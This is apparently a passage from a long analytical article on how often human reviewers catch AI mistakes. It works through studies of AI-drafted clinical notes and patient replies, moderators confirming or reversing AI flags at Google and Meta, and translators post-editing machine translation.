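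Counting only the items that the AI left out also biases the comparison against the AI, because it ignores items that the AI included and the physicians forgot. Three other emergency physicians, who did not know how each note had been produced, rated all the notes for completeness on a five-point scale. The handwritten notes averaged 4.03, the unedited drafts 4.34 and the edited drafts 4.23. Overall, the drafts seem to have left out less than the physicians did.

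Editing made the drafts more concise but slightly lowered their scores for completeness and correctness. The correctness score fell from 4.45 to 4.38. Some edits may therefore have made good text worse, but the drop is small and the raters agreed only weakly on correctness.

### Drafts that clinicians ignore or rewrite

The physicians in Seoul mostly kept what the AI gave them, but clinicians who answer real patients often don't. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 100 clinicians at a large Dutch hospital for 16 weeks. Each clinician saw the patient's message beside an AI draft and chose to start from the draft or from a blank page. The system did not let anyone send a draft straight away.

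| How the clinician replied | Replies | Share of all 919 | Median total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 390 | 42% | 157 seconds |
| Started from the draft, kept less than 10% of it | 302 | 33% | 171 seconds |
| Started from the draft, kept 10% or more | 227 | 25% | 153 seconds |

Clinicians chose the draft 58% of the time, but most of those replies contained hardly any of its text. Some clinicians may have opened the draft by accident. When they kept a substantial part of the draft, the typical reply had an 86% word overlap with it on one measure and 51% on another.

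These clinicians discarded nearly all of the AI's text in three-quarters of their replies, which is good evidence that they weren't simply sending whatever the AI wrote. It is weaker evidence that they checked the drafts carefully, because someone who always starts from a blank page may never have read the draft. The study did not record whether the drafts or the final replies contained errors, so it is unknown whether any mistakes got through in the remaining quarter.

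Rewriting also cancelled out the time the drafts saved. Clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft spent less time writing than those who started from a blank page (74 seconds versus 88) but more time reading beforehand (53 seconds versus 34). The difference in total time, 153 seconds versus 157, could easily be chance. Clinicians who opened the draft and then discarded most of it took the longest.

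Other hospitals have had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers three American pilots in which clinicians initially used between 12% and 20% of the drafts. In one of them, clinicians sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. The review also includes a simulation with cancer patients' questions in which about 7% of the drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death.

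TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that New York University researchers found a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, or 7%, but adds that reviewing the drafts might cancel it out. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes one source of that extra work at a large New York health system, where the software drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% that received no reply.

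Drafts may still make the work less tiring. In another pilot that Hu and colleagues review, clinicians spent as long on messages as before but reported a lower workload and less exhaustion.

### Dartmouth's estimate of the editing burden

Seegmiller and colleagues estimated editing without watching anyone edit. They took messages from patients, had models draft replies, and compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently. Precision, P, is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply and could stay. Recall, R, is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. They combine the two into a single score:

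score = 2PR/(P + R)

The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions on what good replies contain, had a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.43 and an average score of 0.26. The researchers interpret the average score as a 26% reduction in editing.

The 26% reduction is relative to deleting the whole draft and writing a new reply, not to writing without AI. Suppose the clinician wants to send 100 words. The draft supplies 43 of them, which make up a fifth of its 215 words. She has to delete 172 words and add 57, for a total of 229 changes. Deleting the whole draft and writing her own reply would take 315, so editing takes about 27% fewer. (The small difference from 26% comes from working with averages.) Without a draft, she would have typed 100 words. The draft saves her from typing 43 words, but she has to read 215 and delete most of them. This may still be worthwhile because deleting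 is quick, but the score doesn't measure whether it is.

The score also does not measure errors. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored 0.24, about the same as the best model. Most of the estimated rewriting therefore reflects ordinary differences between clinicians, so a newer model might not score much higher unless it learned the habits of the clinician it was drafting for.

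Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author quoted by Dartmouth, guesses that drafts will help substantially once physicians have to edit less than 30% of the text. The team has not yet measured how long real editing takes.

### What clinicians change in visit notes

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edits in 200 notes from the University of California, Irvine. Most concerned clinical content. Tests, procedures and orders featured in 40% of the edits, symptoms in 30%, medications in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. Some edits fell into more than one category. One clinician replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with 500 mg. Others changed "due to" to "likely due to" because the draft had presented a suspicion as a fact.

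These clinicians were plainly reading for substance. But the researchers did not check the drafts or the final notes for accuracy, and they chose only notes that clinicians had edited. The study therefore doesn't show what share of errors clinicians catch or how often they leave a draft unchanged.

Clinicians make many edits for reasons other than correcting errors. In the interviews with 30 clinicians at the same university, 26 said they edited to make notes more professional or quicker to read, and 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary reasons. Only 17 mentioned correcting inaccuracies.

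The Davis pilot shows that physicians can edit heavily even when they find little wrong with the drafts. Its ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect quality score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data. The median across all specialties was 9%, and individual physicians' averages ranged from 2% to 69%. About two-thirds of the rated drafts had a perfect score, so even a perfect reviewer could have left many of them alone, and the 15% of notes that physicians left untouched are not by themselves evidence of carelessness.

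### Where the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% comes from

O'Kane and colleagues write that human review reduces clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018), in which Zhou, Blackley and colleagues studied 217 notes that American physicians dictated in 2016. The software transcribed what the physicians said, and no language model summarised it. Professional transcriptionists then corrected the text before physicians reviewed and signed it. Because O'Kane and colleagues give the figures in a passage about clinicians who approve AI drafts, a reader could easily take them as results for AI scribes.

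| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in all notes |
|---|---|---|
| Software transcript | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The percentages are the share of notes with at least one such error, so the catch rate has to be calculated from the last column. Transcriptionists removed 91% of the errors, and physicians removed 49% of those that remained. Both are net figures, since a reviewer can also add errors. Physicians accounted for 20 of the 447 errors removed. They might have caught a larger share if they had reviewed the original drafts, because the transcriptionists had already dealt with the easier errors.

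Two reviews in a row worked well. The signed notes had about 0.3 errors of any kind per 100 words, compared with 0.45 in typed notes from an earlier study by the same group. But some physicians had barely looked at the notes they signed. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they type a row of question marks for the physician to replace, and 16 of the signed notes still contained one. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

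The physicians' corrections also partly support the idea that omissions are harder to catch. Errors in which one word replaced another fell by 42% at the signing stage, while missing words fell by only 24%. But extra words fell by just 18%, so absence can't fully explain why some errors were caught less often. In one note, the software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed" from an oxycodone prescription, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it.

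With most AI scribes, the clinician is the only reviewer. If the physicians at Davis also caught about half of the serious errors, roughly 200 of the pilot's 7,545 notes would still have contained one. Zhou and colleagues warned in 2018 that leaving all the editing to clinicians could increase errors if they lacked the time to review properly. Some services have a human scribe check the AI's draft before the clinician sees it, which is closer to the arrangement that produced the 7.8%.

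## Moderators who review posts and photos flagged by AI

Software flags posts and photos that may break a platform's rules or the law, and a moderator decides whether they do. The moderator usually knows only what the post or photo shows, whereas a doctor who signs an AI-drafted visit note was in the room with the patient. If the moderator confirms a mistaken flag, an innocent user can lose an account or a business, or come under police investigation.

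The AI's mistake here is usually a flag on something harmless, so the catch rate is the share of those flags that moderators dismiss. Moderators rarely see what the software failed to flag unless a user reports it. When Google and Meta defended their moderation, both cited low or falling error rates, but neither gave a catch rate. The closest measurement comes from a 2026 experiment in which people reported illegal posts with an AI's help. They corrected 46% or 74% of the AI's wrong suggestions, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions.

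### From flag to appeal

Writing for Google, Jasper (2022) describes two ways the company finds images of child sexual abuse in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*. Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of each file with the fingerprints of known abuse images, and about 90% of the imagery Google reports matches one. For new images, Google uses an AI classifier that looks for patterns found in confirmed examples. A specialist checks each new image before Google reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house that passes cases to the police. Google often suspends the account as well, and the user can appeal.

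When a hash match flags a file, a person may have already judged another copy of it. EPIC, a privacy group, describes a court case about whether the files that police opened were the same as ones a Google employee had already viewed. Matches can also be wrong. According to the digital rights group EFF, LinkedIn's matches led to 75 accounts being reported to European authorities in the second half of 2021, but manual review confirmed abuse material in only 31 of those cases.

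On other platforms, moderators may review a comment after the AI has already acted on it. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) describes the comment sections of the news portal AOL, where an AI system either publishes a comment and sends it to a moderator to check, or holds it until a moderator approves it. Strictly speaking, only the second process is human-in-the-loop review. On Reddit, a bot often removes a comment at once, and a volunteer moderator may restore it later.

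Google says its reviewers have backgrounds in fields such as law, social work and cyber investigation, and receive special training and access to counselling. Jasper doesn't say how long they spend on an image or what they earn. The best clue to the workload comes from the next stage, NCMEC, which received about 80,000 reports a day in 2021 and had 40 analysts to handle them. If they had divided the reports evenly, each analyst would have had 2,000 a day, or about 14 seconds per report in an eight-hour shift. But most reports concern images that NCMEC has seen before, and the analysts concentrate on possible new victims.

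Reddit's volunteer moderators often work under time pressure, according to *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026), which cites an estimate that their unpaid labour is worth at least $3.4 million a year. Paid moderators may have to look at violent or degrading material all day. *Platforms on the hook* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) traces the staffing problem back to John Milton, who argued in the 17th century that a censor of books would need to be "studious, learned, and judicious" and would find the work "tedious and unpleasing". Bainbridge made much the same complaint about monitoring factories.

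### Two fathers and their medical photos

The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes the case of a San Francisco father whom it calls Mark. In February 2021, he photographed his toddler's swollen penis because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. A doctor reviewed the photos and prescribed antibiotics, which cleared up the problem. Mark's phone automatically copied the photos to Google's servers, where the classifier flagged them as possible new abuse images.

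Two days after Mark took the photos, Google disabled his account. He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and pictures, as well as the phone number he needed to receive security codes for other accounts. A day later, the same thing happened to Cassio, a father in Houston who had taken photos of his son's infection at a paediatrician's request.

Human moderators had agreed with the software in both cases, according to a later Times article quoted in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*. Google reported both fathers, and NCMEC counted their sons among the more than 4,260 potential new child victims it alerted authorities to that year. The police were the first to conclude that nothing was wrong.

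| Stage | Information available | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Google's classifier | The photos | Flagged them |
| Google's moderators | The photos and, in Mark's case, later the rest of the account | Confirmed the flag |
| Mark's first appeal | His explanation of the infection | Rejected, with no reason given |
| San Francisco police | Everything Google held on Mark | No crime |
| Houston police | Cassio's messages with the paediatrician | Cleared him |
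| Mark's second appeal | The police report | Rejected |

The photos could not show the nurse's request, the appointment or the diagnosis. Kate Klonick, a law professor, told The New York Times that it was hard to account for "things that are invisible in a photo", such as the photographer's intentions. The reporter, who saw Mark's pictures, found the decision to flag them understandable because they were explicit. A moderator who saw only the photos could reasonably have confirmed the flag.

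The rejected appeals are harder to defend. Google had Mark's explanation by then, and later a police report that supported it. These gave reviewers the context they could not have gotten from looking at the photos longer. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who studies these crimes, speculated that Google finds it easier to deny service to people like Mark than to decide what parents may photograph.

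Google stood by both decisions. Claire Lilley, its head of child safety operations, said reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photos, but Mark had photographed a swelling, so the absence of a rash proves little. Lilley also said the wider review of his account had found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember it but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning. The police had access to the same account and found no abuse in it. 9to5Google's *Google locked parent’s account over medical photos of their child* quotes a statement from Google that its experts consult paediatricians so that they can recognise when a user may be seeking medical advice.

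These two cases can't show how often moderators confirm a mistaken flag. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over abuse material in 2021, and many of its reports will have helped protect children. A manager at NCMEC told The New York Times that Google's ability to find new images was an example of the system working as it should. But people wrongly accused of abusing children have good reason to keep quiet, so journalists have probably found only a fraction of Google's mistakes.

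Jasper writes that Google has an "incredibly low false positive rate" but doesn't give the rate or define a false positive. If the term means a flag that Google's own reviewers later reject, neither father's case would count.

Google has since changed the process. Jasper promised that users would be able to send documents from doctors or the police with an appeal. Google now reviews these appeals up to twice, and it may respond to some violations with a warning instead of disabling the account. Despite these changes, neither of the two fathers had recovered his account, the reporter told Pixel Envy, although one got some of his data back from the police.

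A mother in Colorado lost her Google account but got it back after four months. *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (Tsai, 2023) quotes the Times report on the case. Her nine-year-old had used an old phone of hers to upload a video of himself dancing naked. Google at first refused to reconsider, then restored the account after the newspaper asked about it.

### Wrongful bans at Meta

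Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has faced similar complaints on a larger scale. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that more than 500 people contacted the broadcaster to say they had lost accounts, often over false accusations of child sexual exploitation. One was a former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan. Instagram banned him in May 2025, and he spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator then checked the case and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account and apologised, saying he had done nothing wrong. It banned him again within hours of the BBC's questions to Meta's press office.

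Meta didn't explain any of these decisions to Ryan or the BBC, so it is unclear whether the moderator saw something misleading or simply agreed with the software. Meta denied having a wider problem on Facebook or Instagram, though it often lifted bans after the BBC raised them.

In March 2026, Meta announced that AI would make more of the decisions about bans and appeals, and it later laid off some of the people who had made them. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays newspaper reports on the results, including the case of Camille Hanson and her husband, who run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. Meta flagged their accounts for fraud and deception, rejected an appeal a week later and told them they could not ask for another review.

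Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. He also said older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. That is a fair defence of the new tools, but it doesn't explain why the appeals failed. The 13% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often staff made mistakes and who decided what counted as one. If staff were wrong in 10% of cases, the new tools would still be wrong in 8.7%.

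A moderator who looked only at the flagged content would not have prevented all of these bans. Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts. They may have posted material that was correctly flagged, and a moderator would have needed the login records to tell who posted it.

Complaints continued in October 2026, when Meta blocked the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, and then apologised. In *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, Ströbele Romero (2026) reports that critics accuse Meta of censorship because its bans often hit queer and progressive accounts. Meta gives no clear reasons for the bans, so outsiders can't easily test the accusation.

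### What the law requires on appeal, and what reversal rates mean

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to handle appeals under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The Hansons live where this rule applies, so Meta would seem to have broken it if software alone rejected their appeal. But "supervision" is loose enough that a manager who oversees an automated system and samples its decisions could arguably satisfy the requirement without reading the Hansons' appeal.

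In June, the Oversight Board (2026), a panel that rules on disputed moderation decisions at Meta, agreed with banning a user for threatening a journalist but raised "due process concerns" about how the company disables accounts. The board wants social media companies to let users give written reasons for an appeal, prioritize human review in edge cases, and publish meaningful data on the accounts they disable.

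Such data might include a reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed. Neither Google's public description of its appeals process nor Meta's reply about the 2026 bans gave one. A reversal rate would be useful, but it differs from an error rate because it also depends on who appeals and how well the platform reviews the appeals. Suppose a platform bans 10,000 accounts, 500 of them wrongly, and 200 of the wrongly banned users appeal. The appeals team restores 100 of those 200 accounts, and mistakenly restores 5% of the accounts whose owners deserved the ban.

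| | Many guilty users appeal | Few guilty users appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bans that were wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Appeals from wrongly banned users | 200 | 200 |
| Appeals from rightly banned users | 800 | 100 |
| Accounts restored | 140 | 105 |
| Reversal rate | 14% | 35% |

In both columns, the platform makes the same number of mistakes and leaves 400 innocent users banned. If it rejected every appeal, its reversal rate would be zero, which could be mistaken for a perfect record. Mark's two rejected appeals would have lowered Google's rate. Reversals after a journalist's call are also a poor guide to how the ordinary process performs.

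A platform could estimate the error rate by having a separate team recheck a random sample of bans, whether or not the users had appealed. The team would need the context that the first moderator lacked, or it would make the same mistakes.

### When moderators disagree with each other

A recheck requires somebody who can say which decisions were right. In May 2023, a politician in Pakistan told parliament that public officials, himself included, should face "hanging" for their part in a political crisis. A news outlet posted the speech on Facebook. Vargas Penagos reports that Meta's software flagged the video 45 times as possible incitement to violence. Two human reviewers disagreed about whether it was a violation. Policy experts at Meta decided the video could stay up, and the Oversight Board agreed.

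Forty-five flags may be weak evidence, because software that misreads a figure of speech once may misread it every time. The two reviewers had to decide whether the speaker was inciting violence or using heated political language, which requires knowing Pakistani politics as well as the rule.

Alipour and colleagues measured how often such disagreement occurs on Reddit, using 4.3 million decisions to remove or approve posts and comments in 24 communities over the five years to November 2022. They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, had made opposing decisions, and they put the disputed share at about one in seven. That figure seems to be a share of decisions, and every disputed case involves at least two decisions, so the share of posts and comments in dispute could be nearer 8%. The communities had all chosen to publish their logs, and many dealt with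 politics or other controversial subjects, so the rate may be lower elsewhere.

In 87% of the disputes, a bot acted first and a human last, and in 93% of those the human restored something the bot had removed. (The paper also reports that only 46% of disputed cases involved a bot, which is consistent with the 87% only if the 46% counts decisions, not cases.) Many of the bots' mistakes were crude. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren".

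These volunteers did useful work, but their catch rate can't be calculated from the logs. If a bot wrongly removes a comment and nobody notices, the removal counts as undisputed. A moderator who reviews a removal and lets it stand may leave no record.

The researchers also tested how well a comment's text predicted the final decision. The decision was easier to predict when humans had reversed a bot than when a human decision was undisputed, and harder when humans had disagreed with each other. The best of six language models scored 0.59 on the reversed bot decisions and 0.51 on the disputes, on a measure where guessing gives about 0.5. Stronger models have since come out, but they would have the same problem if the decision depended on something outside the comment, such as the user's history or the rest of the conversation.

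When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the moderator who reversed it had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. The difference is weak evidence for that, because 51 days is short for a role people can hold for years, and a senior moderator may prevail because of rank.

### Whose decision counts as right

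Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Almost anyone would agree that the bot was wrong about the comment containing "entrenched", but two trained reviewers applied the same rule to the Pakistani speech and gave opposite answers. Alipour and colleagues treat the last decision in each case as correct. That is practical for studying disputes, but it can't measure how good the reviewers are, because it counts whoever acts last as right.

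Barnoy's study covers ten real AOL comments in categories such as violence, hate speech and personal attacks. For each comment, Barnoy had the AI system's initial decision, a professional moderator's final ruling, and votes from up to 863 registered users on whether it should stay up. The AI and the moderators agreed on six of the ten. Of the other four, the moderators blocked three that the AI had published and published one that it had held back.

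Barnoy doesn't calculate catch rates, but the published results are detailed enough to do so under two different standards:

| Who decides what is right | AI errors | Errors the moderators caught | Correct AI decisions the moderators changed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The professional moderators | 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| The majority of users | 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 6 |

The moderators make no errors by their own standard, but by the users' standard they catch a quarter of the AI's errors and add more than they remove. The figures in the second row could easily change, because there are only ten comments and users were split almost evenly on two of them. Counting a hold as a decision to block is also a simplification, since a hold is a request for a decision.

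Neither group is an obvious authority. The moderators work for a company that sets the rules and has its own risks to manage. The users were volunteers who saw each comment without the surrounding conversation. Many of them agreed that a comment was bad but disagreed about the penalty. In 35% of the votes to leave a comment up, the reason given was that it was toxic but not enough to justify removal. More careful reading by the moderators would not settle such disagreements.

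A platform can still name an authority, as Meta does with its policy experts and the Oversight Board, and measure how often ordinary moderators reach the same answer. This is a reasonable way to check that moderators treat users consistently, but it doesn't show whether the authority's own judgments are right. The moderators who reviewed the Google photos failed if the standard is the police's conclusion that no crime occurred, but succeeded if it is Google's own final decision.

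### An interface that weighs the evidence

Users who report illegal posts also pass on AI outputs if software helps them fill in the form. Under the Digital Services Act, a user who reports a post must explain why it is illegal, which is difficult without legal training. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested two ways a language model could help. They recruited 489 people in Germany, none chosen for legal expertise, and analysed data from 450. Each participant saw a simulated feed of 12 posts, 10 harmless and two illegal, and had to pick the provision of German criminal law that applied to the illegal ones. The researchers based the posts on real court cases, so the correct answers were better established than in most moderation.

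A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw one suggested provision highlighted, with a short reason for choosing it. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. Both groups with AI help got correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other. The last group was still exposed to the mistake, because the wrong provision came with the strongest supporting arguments.

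| | Plain suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right provision when the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |
| Chose the right provision when the AI was right | 87% | 82% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The arguments raised the catch rate (first row) by 28 percentage points. They helped most when the AI's wrong answer was legally close to the right one, the kind of mistake people found hardest to reject. They helped less when the AI proposed an irrelevant provision, because participants often rejected it under either design.

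When the AI was right, the arguments slowed the typical participant by about 32 seconds, or 16%. The evidence for this delay is borderline, and the drop in accuracy from 87% to 82% could be due to chance. If both differences are real, showing the arguments would reduce total mistakes only when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, reviewing 1,000 reports would produce about 154 mistakes with the plain suggestion and 184 with the arguments, compared with 50 if every suggestion were accepted unread.

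Real users would probably do worse than these participants, who could earn a bonus of up to £2 for good answers. The researchers also excluded people who had reported harmless posts.

Choosing the right law more often didn't lead to better reports in other respects. Two trained raters found participants' written explanations no better when they saw arguments than when they saw a plain suggestion or had no AI. When the AI proposed a provision that was too broad, 92% of participants who saw arguments still asked for a severe measure such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw a plain suggestion. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that weighing the evidence made people more lenient.

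A moderator who spends 236 seconds on each report could decide about 120 in an eight-hour shift. That is too slow for the first review of a large platform's flags. This pace would be more practical for appeals, where cases are fewer and the user can supply facts the first moderator could not see.

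## Translators and non-speakers who pass on machine translation

Professional translators increasingly work by post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. They usually have the original beside the translation, so they can check every sentence. Other people publish machine translations in a language they read poorly or not at all, so they are unlikely to notice errors.

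A catch rate for translators can be calculated from two studies, and it was about half in both. Professional translators corrected 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in medical and social media texts. A small group of translators and linguists corrected 54% of the errors that machine translation had made in research abstracts. The cases of non-speakers come from Wikipedia, and no catch rate can be calculated from them.

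### Light and full post-editing

In light post-editing, the translator makes the text accurate and understandable but leaves clumsy style alone. Full post-editing should produce a result as good as a human translation. Agencies draw the line between the two in different places. The international standard for post-editing, ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017), sets requirements for full post-editing and for post-editors' skills. It covers light post-editing only in an informative annex, which sets no requirements, so a client who orders the light version can't use the standard to settle how much checking to expect.

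A light post-editor still has to correct a wrong dose, and can find it only by comparing the translation with the original. Light post-editing is meant to save time by fixing less, but it is tempting to compare less too.

Pay can add to that temptation. Agencies often pay by the word, and less for post-editing than for translation. At 4 cents a word, a translator who skims 1,500 words an hour earns $60, while one who compares every sentence with the source and looks up technical terms might manage 750 words and earn $30. Both texts read smoothly, so the client may never notice the difference. A tight deadline has a similar effect, because comparing is the easiest step to skip.

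In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 24 professional translators before testing them. One said that post-editing makes translators "less in touch with the texts" and is often poorly paid. Another said that using it to cut costs lowers quality. These are two people's opinions, and the researchers did not test the effect of pay.

### A reversed finding that reads well

An English medical abstract in the test contained the words "No significant differences were found with respect to principal diagnoses". A correct Dutch version begins "Er werden geen significante verschillen gevonden", where "geen" means "no". The researchers deleted "geen", which left "Er werden significante verschillen gevonden".

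The Dutch sentence is still grammatical, but it now means that the study did find significant differences. Medical abstracts often report such differences, so someone who reads only the Dutch has no reason to suspect an error. A reader can find it only by comparing the Dutch with the English.

All 24 translators, half of them working into Dutch and half into Italian, had the English on the screen. Only 10 restored the negative.

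### Professionals with and without highlighted errors

The missing "geen" was one of 13 serious errors that Sarti and colleagues planted to test whether highlighting suspicious words helps translators. Others included swapped numbers, corrupted acronyms and a verb with its meaning reversed. Of the 42 professionals in the study, six edited the texts in advance to provide a reference, 24 did the main task, and 12 judged the results. The main task covered about 6,800 words, half from biomedical abstracts and half from social media posts.

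The researchers divided the 24 translators into four groups of six, each with a similar mix of fast and slow workers. One group saw plain text. Another saw highlights on the words that the professionals in the reference group had changed. The third saw highlights chosen by a model trained on errors that people had marked, and the fourth saw highlights on words where the translation model's uncertainty was high.

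| Source of the highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% |
| Other professionals' edits | 65% | 63% |
| Model trained to find errors | 62% | 60% |
| Translation model's own uncertainty | 100% | 60% |

Highlights raised the catch rate by 16 to 19 percentage points. Each group had only six translators, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

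Translators left 40% of the planted errors in place even though the uncertainty method had highlighted every one. Out of 100 such errors, they would correct about 44 without highlights and another 16 with them. Translators miss those 16 through inattention, so they might also catch them by reading more slowly. The other 40 are harder to explain. Some translators may not have known the right term. When one document contained a corrupted acronym in three places, nobody in the group without highlights corrected any of them. Others may have taken the highlight for a false alarm, since translators changed only 20% to 25% of the text this method highlighted. One translator called highlights "more of an eye distraction".

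There is little sign here that highlights made translators read the rest of the text less carefully. The trained model missed three of the planted errors in both languages, and translators who saw its highlights corrected those errors about as often (36%) as translators who saw no highlights (39%).

The highlights' effect on translators' speed varied with the type of text. On biomedical texts, two-thirds of the translators who had used highlights were slower with them than without, some by a factor of two. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster, some by a factor of three. The researchers suggest that translators may stop to check a highlighted medical term, while awkward wording in a post is quick to fix.

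Most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the groups with highlights corrected more of the planted errors. An agency that decided whether to keep the highlights by asking its translators would probably drop them.

### Errors that remain after professional editing

For 148 passages, the 12 judges also marked every error they could find before and after editing. These are the totals for the group without highlights, with the average Italian and average Dutch translator added together:

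| Type of error | In the machine translation | After post-editing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | 102 | 65 | 36% |
| Text that reads badly | 70 | 56 | 20% |
| Grammar | 43 | 34 | 21% |
| Punctuation and spelling | 30 | 18 | 40% |
| Omitted or untranslated text | 19 | 7 | 63% |
| Other | 20 | 19 | 5% |
| All errors | 284 | 199 | 30% |

These are net figures, so they don't show any errors that the translators added. They look poor mainly because most of the errors were minor, and minor errors fell by only 18%. Errors that the judges rated as major fell by 54%, from 94 to 43. It makes sense for a busy translator to concentrate on major errors.

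Doctors had trouble catching omissions in AI-drafted notes, but these translators corrected most of the omissions in the machine translations. The numbers are small, but the result is plausible because a translator can see when an English sentence has no Dutch one beside it. A single missing word, such as "geen" ("no"), is much harder to see.

The amount of text translators changed was a poor guide to the share of errors they removed. Without highlights, the Dutch translators changed 14% of the text and removed 25% of the errors, while the Italian translators changed 5% and removed 35%.

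The highlights had no consistent effect on these totals. The Italians who had highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty left more errors than those with no highlights (119 compared with 98), while the Dutch left fewer (84 compared with 101). Each figure is an average of three people, so individual differences could easily explain the opposite results.

Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between a translator's speed and how much the text improved. This is good evidence that naturally fast translators aren't necessarily careless. It is weaker evidence about the effect of deadlines, because these translators set their own pace, and someone who has to work twice as fast as usual may do worse. Nearly all of them had more than two years of experience, so the study also can't show how beginners would do.

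### Translators and subject experts

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, tested a different kind of skill. Three commercial or public systems translated English abstracts about natural language processing (the study of how computers handle language) into French. Two groups then edited the translations, one of 16 researchers in the field and the other of four students and professors from a university translation programme. Everyone was told to make the text fit for a French journal, and the instruction mentioned no deadline. Annotators then marked the errors in 24 translations that both groups had edited.

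| | Researchers in the field | Translators and linguists |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 353 | 358 |
| Corrected | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Left untouched | 68 | 131 |
| New errors in text that was right | 33 | 26 |
| Errors after editing | 131 | 190 |

The translators left nearly twice as many errors untouched as the researchers did. Minder and colleagues suggest that this may be because translators learn to change only what they must, or because these translators lacked the specialist knowledge to see what was wrong. A new instruction could fix only the first problem. The errors in technical terms suggest that the translators lacked knowledge. The machine translation systems made between 4.5 and 8.1 such errors per abstract, depending on the system. The researchers left 1.6 and the translators left 2.6.

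However, the comparison favours the researchers because the study encouraged them to edit their own papers, so they knew what each sentence was supposed to say. A group of four is also too small to represent translators in general, and all of the errors that the annotators rated as critical were in one person's version of one text.

Despite their expertise in the subject, the researchers were more likely than the translators to omit something or translate too literally, and the translators stayed closer to the original meaning. Both groups also changed text that was already right. A quarter of the researchers' changes to such text introduced an error, as did about a third of the translators'. An agency could combine their skills by having a translator edit the text and a specialist read it afterwards, though the study didn't test this.

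Automatic scoring would not have captured most of the benefit of editing. On COMET, a widely used program that rates translations, the texts improved by less than one point out of 100 for both the researchers and the translators. On the scale based on the annotators' work, the average rose from 62 to 87 for the researchers and to 78 for the translators. An agency that relied on the automatic score might conclude that its post-editors achieved almost nothing.

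### Post-editing and translation from scratch

Translators who work from scratch make mistakes too, so errors left after post-editing don't by themselves count against it. Sarti and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2024) showing that post-editing makes translators more productive and preserves quality across several kinds of text. Nobody in the Sarti study or the French one translated the same texts from scratch, so it is impossible to say whether the 199 errors in the table are more or fewer than unaided professionals would have made.

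The surveyed translators disagreed about which method is better. One preferred post-editing where a text needs consistent wording, another said it produces unnatural sentences, and a third said a bad machine translation is worse than none in specialised fields. These views are compatible, because the value of a machine draft depends on its quality and on the kind of text the client wants.

Translations of similar average quality can also carry different risks. Someone who translates the medical sentence herself has to read the English "No" before writing anything, while a post-editor can read a finished Dutch sentence first and find it convincing. Reversed meanings therefore seem likely to survive more often in post-edited text, even if the text as a whole is no worse. An overall quality score could easily miss this difference. In *QE4PE*, the scores for whole passages barely reflected the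 improvement in correcting planted errors.

### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Someone who doesn't know the language can check that a translation preserves names, numbers and links, but can't understand the sentences, so they catch almost no errors of meaning.

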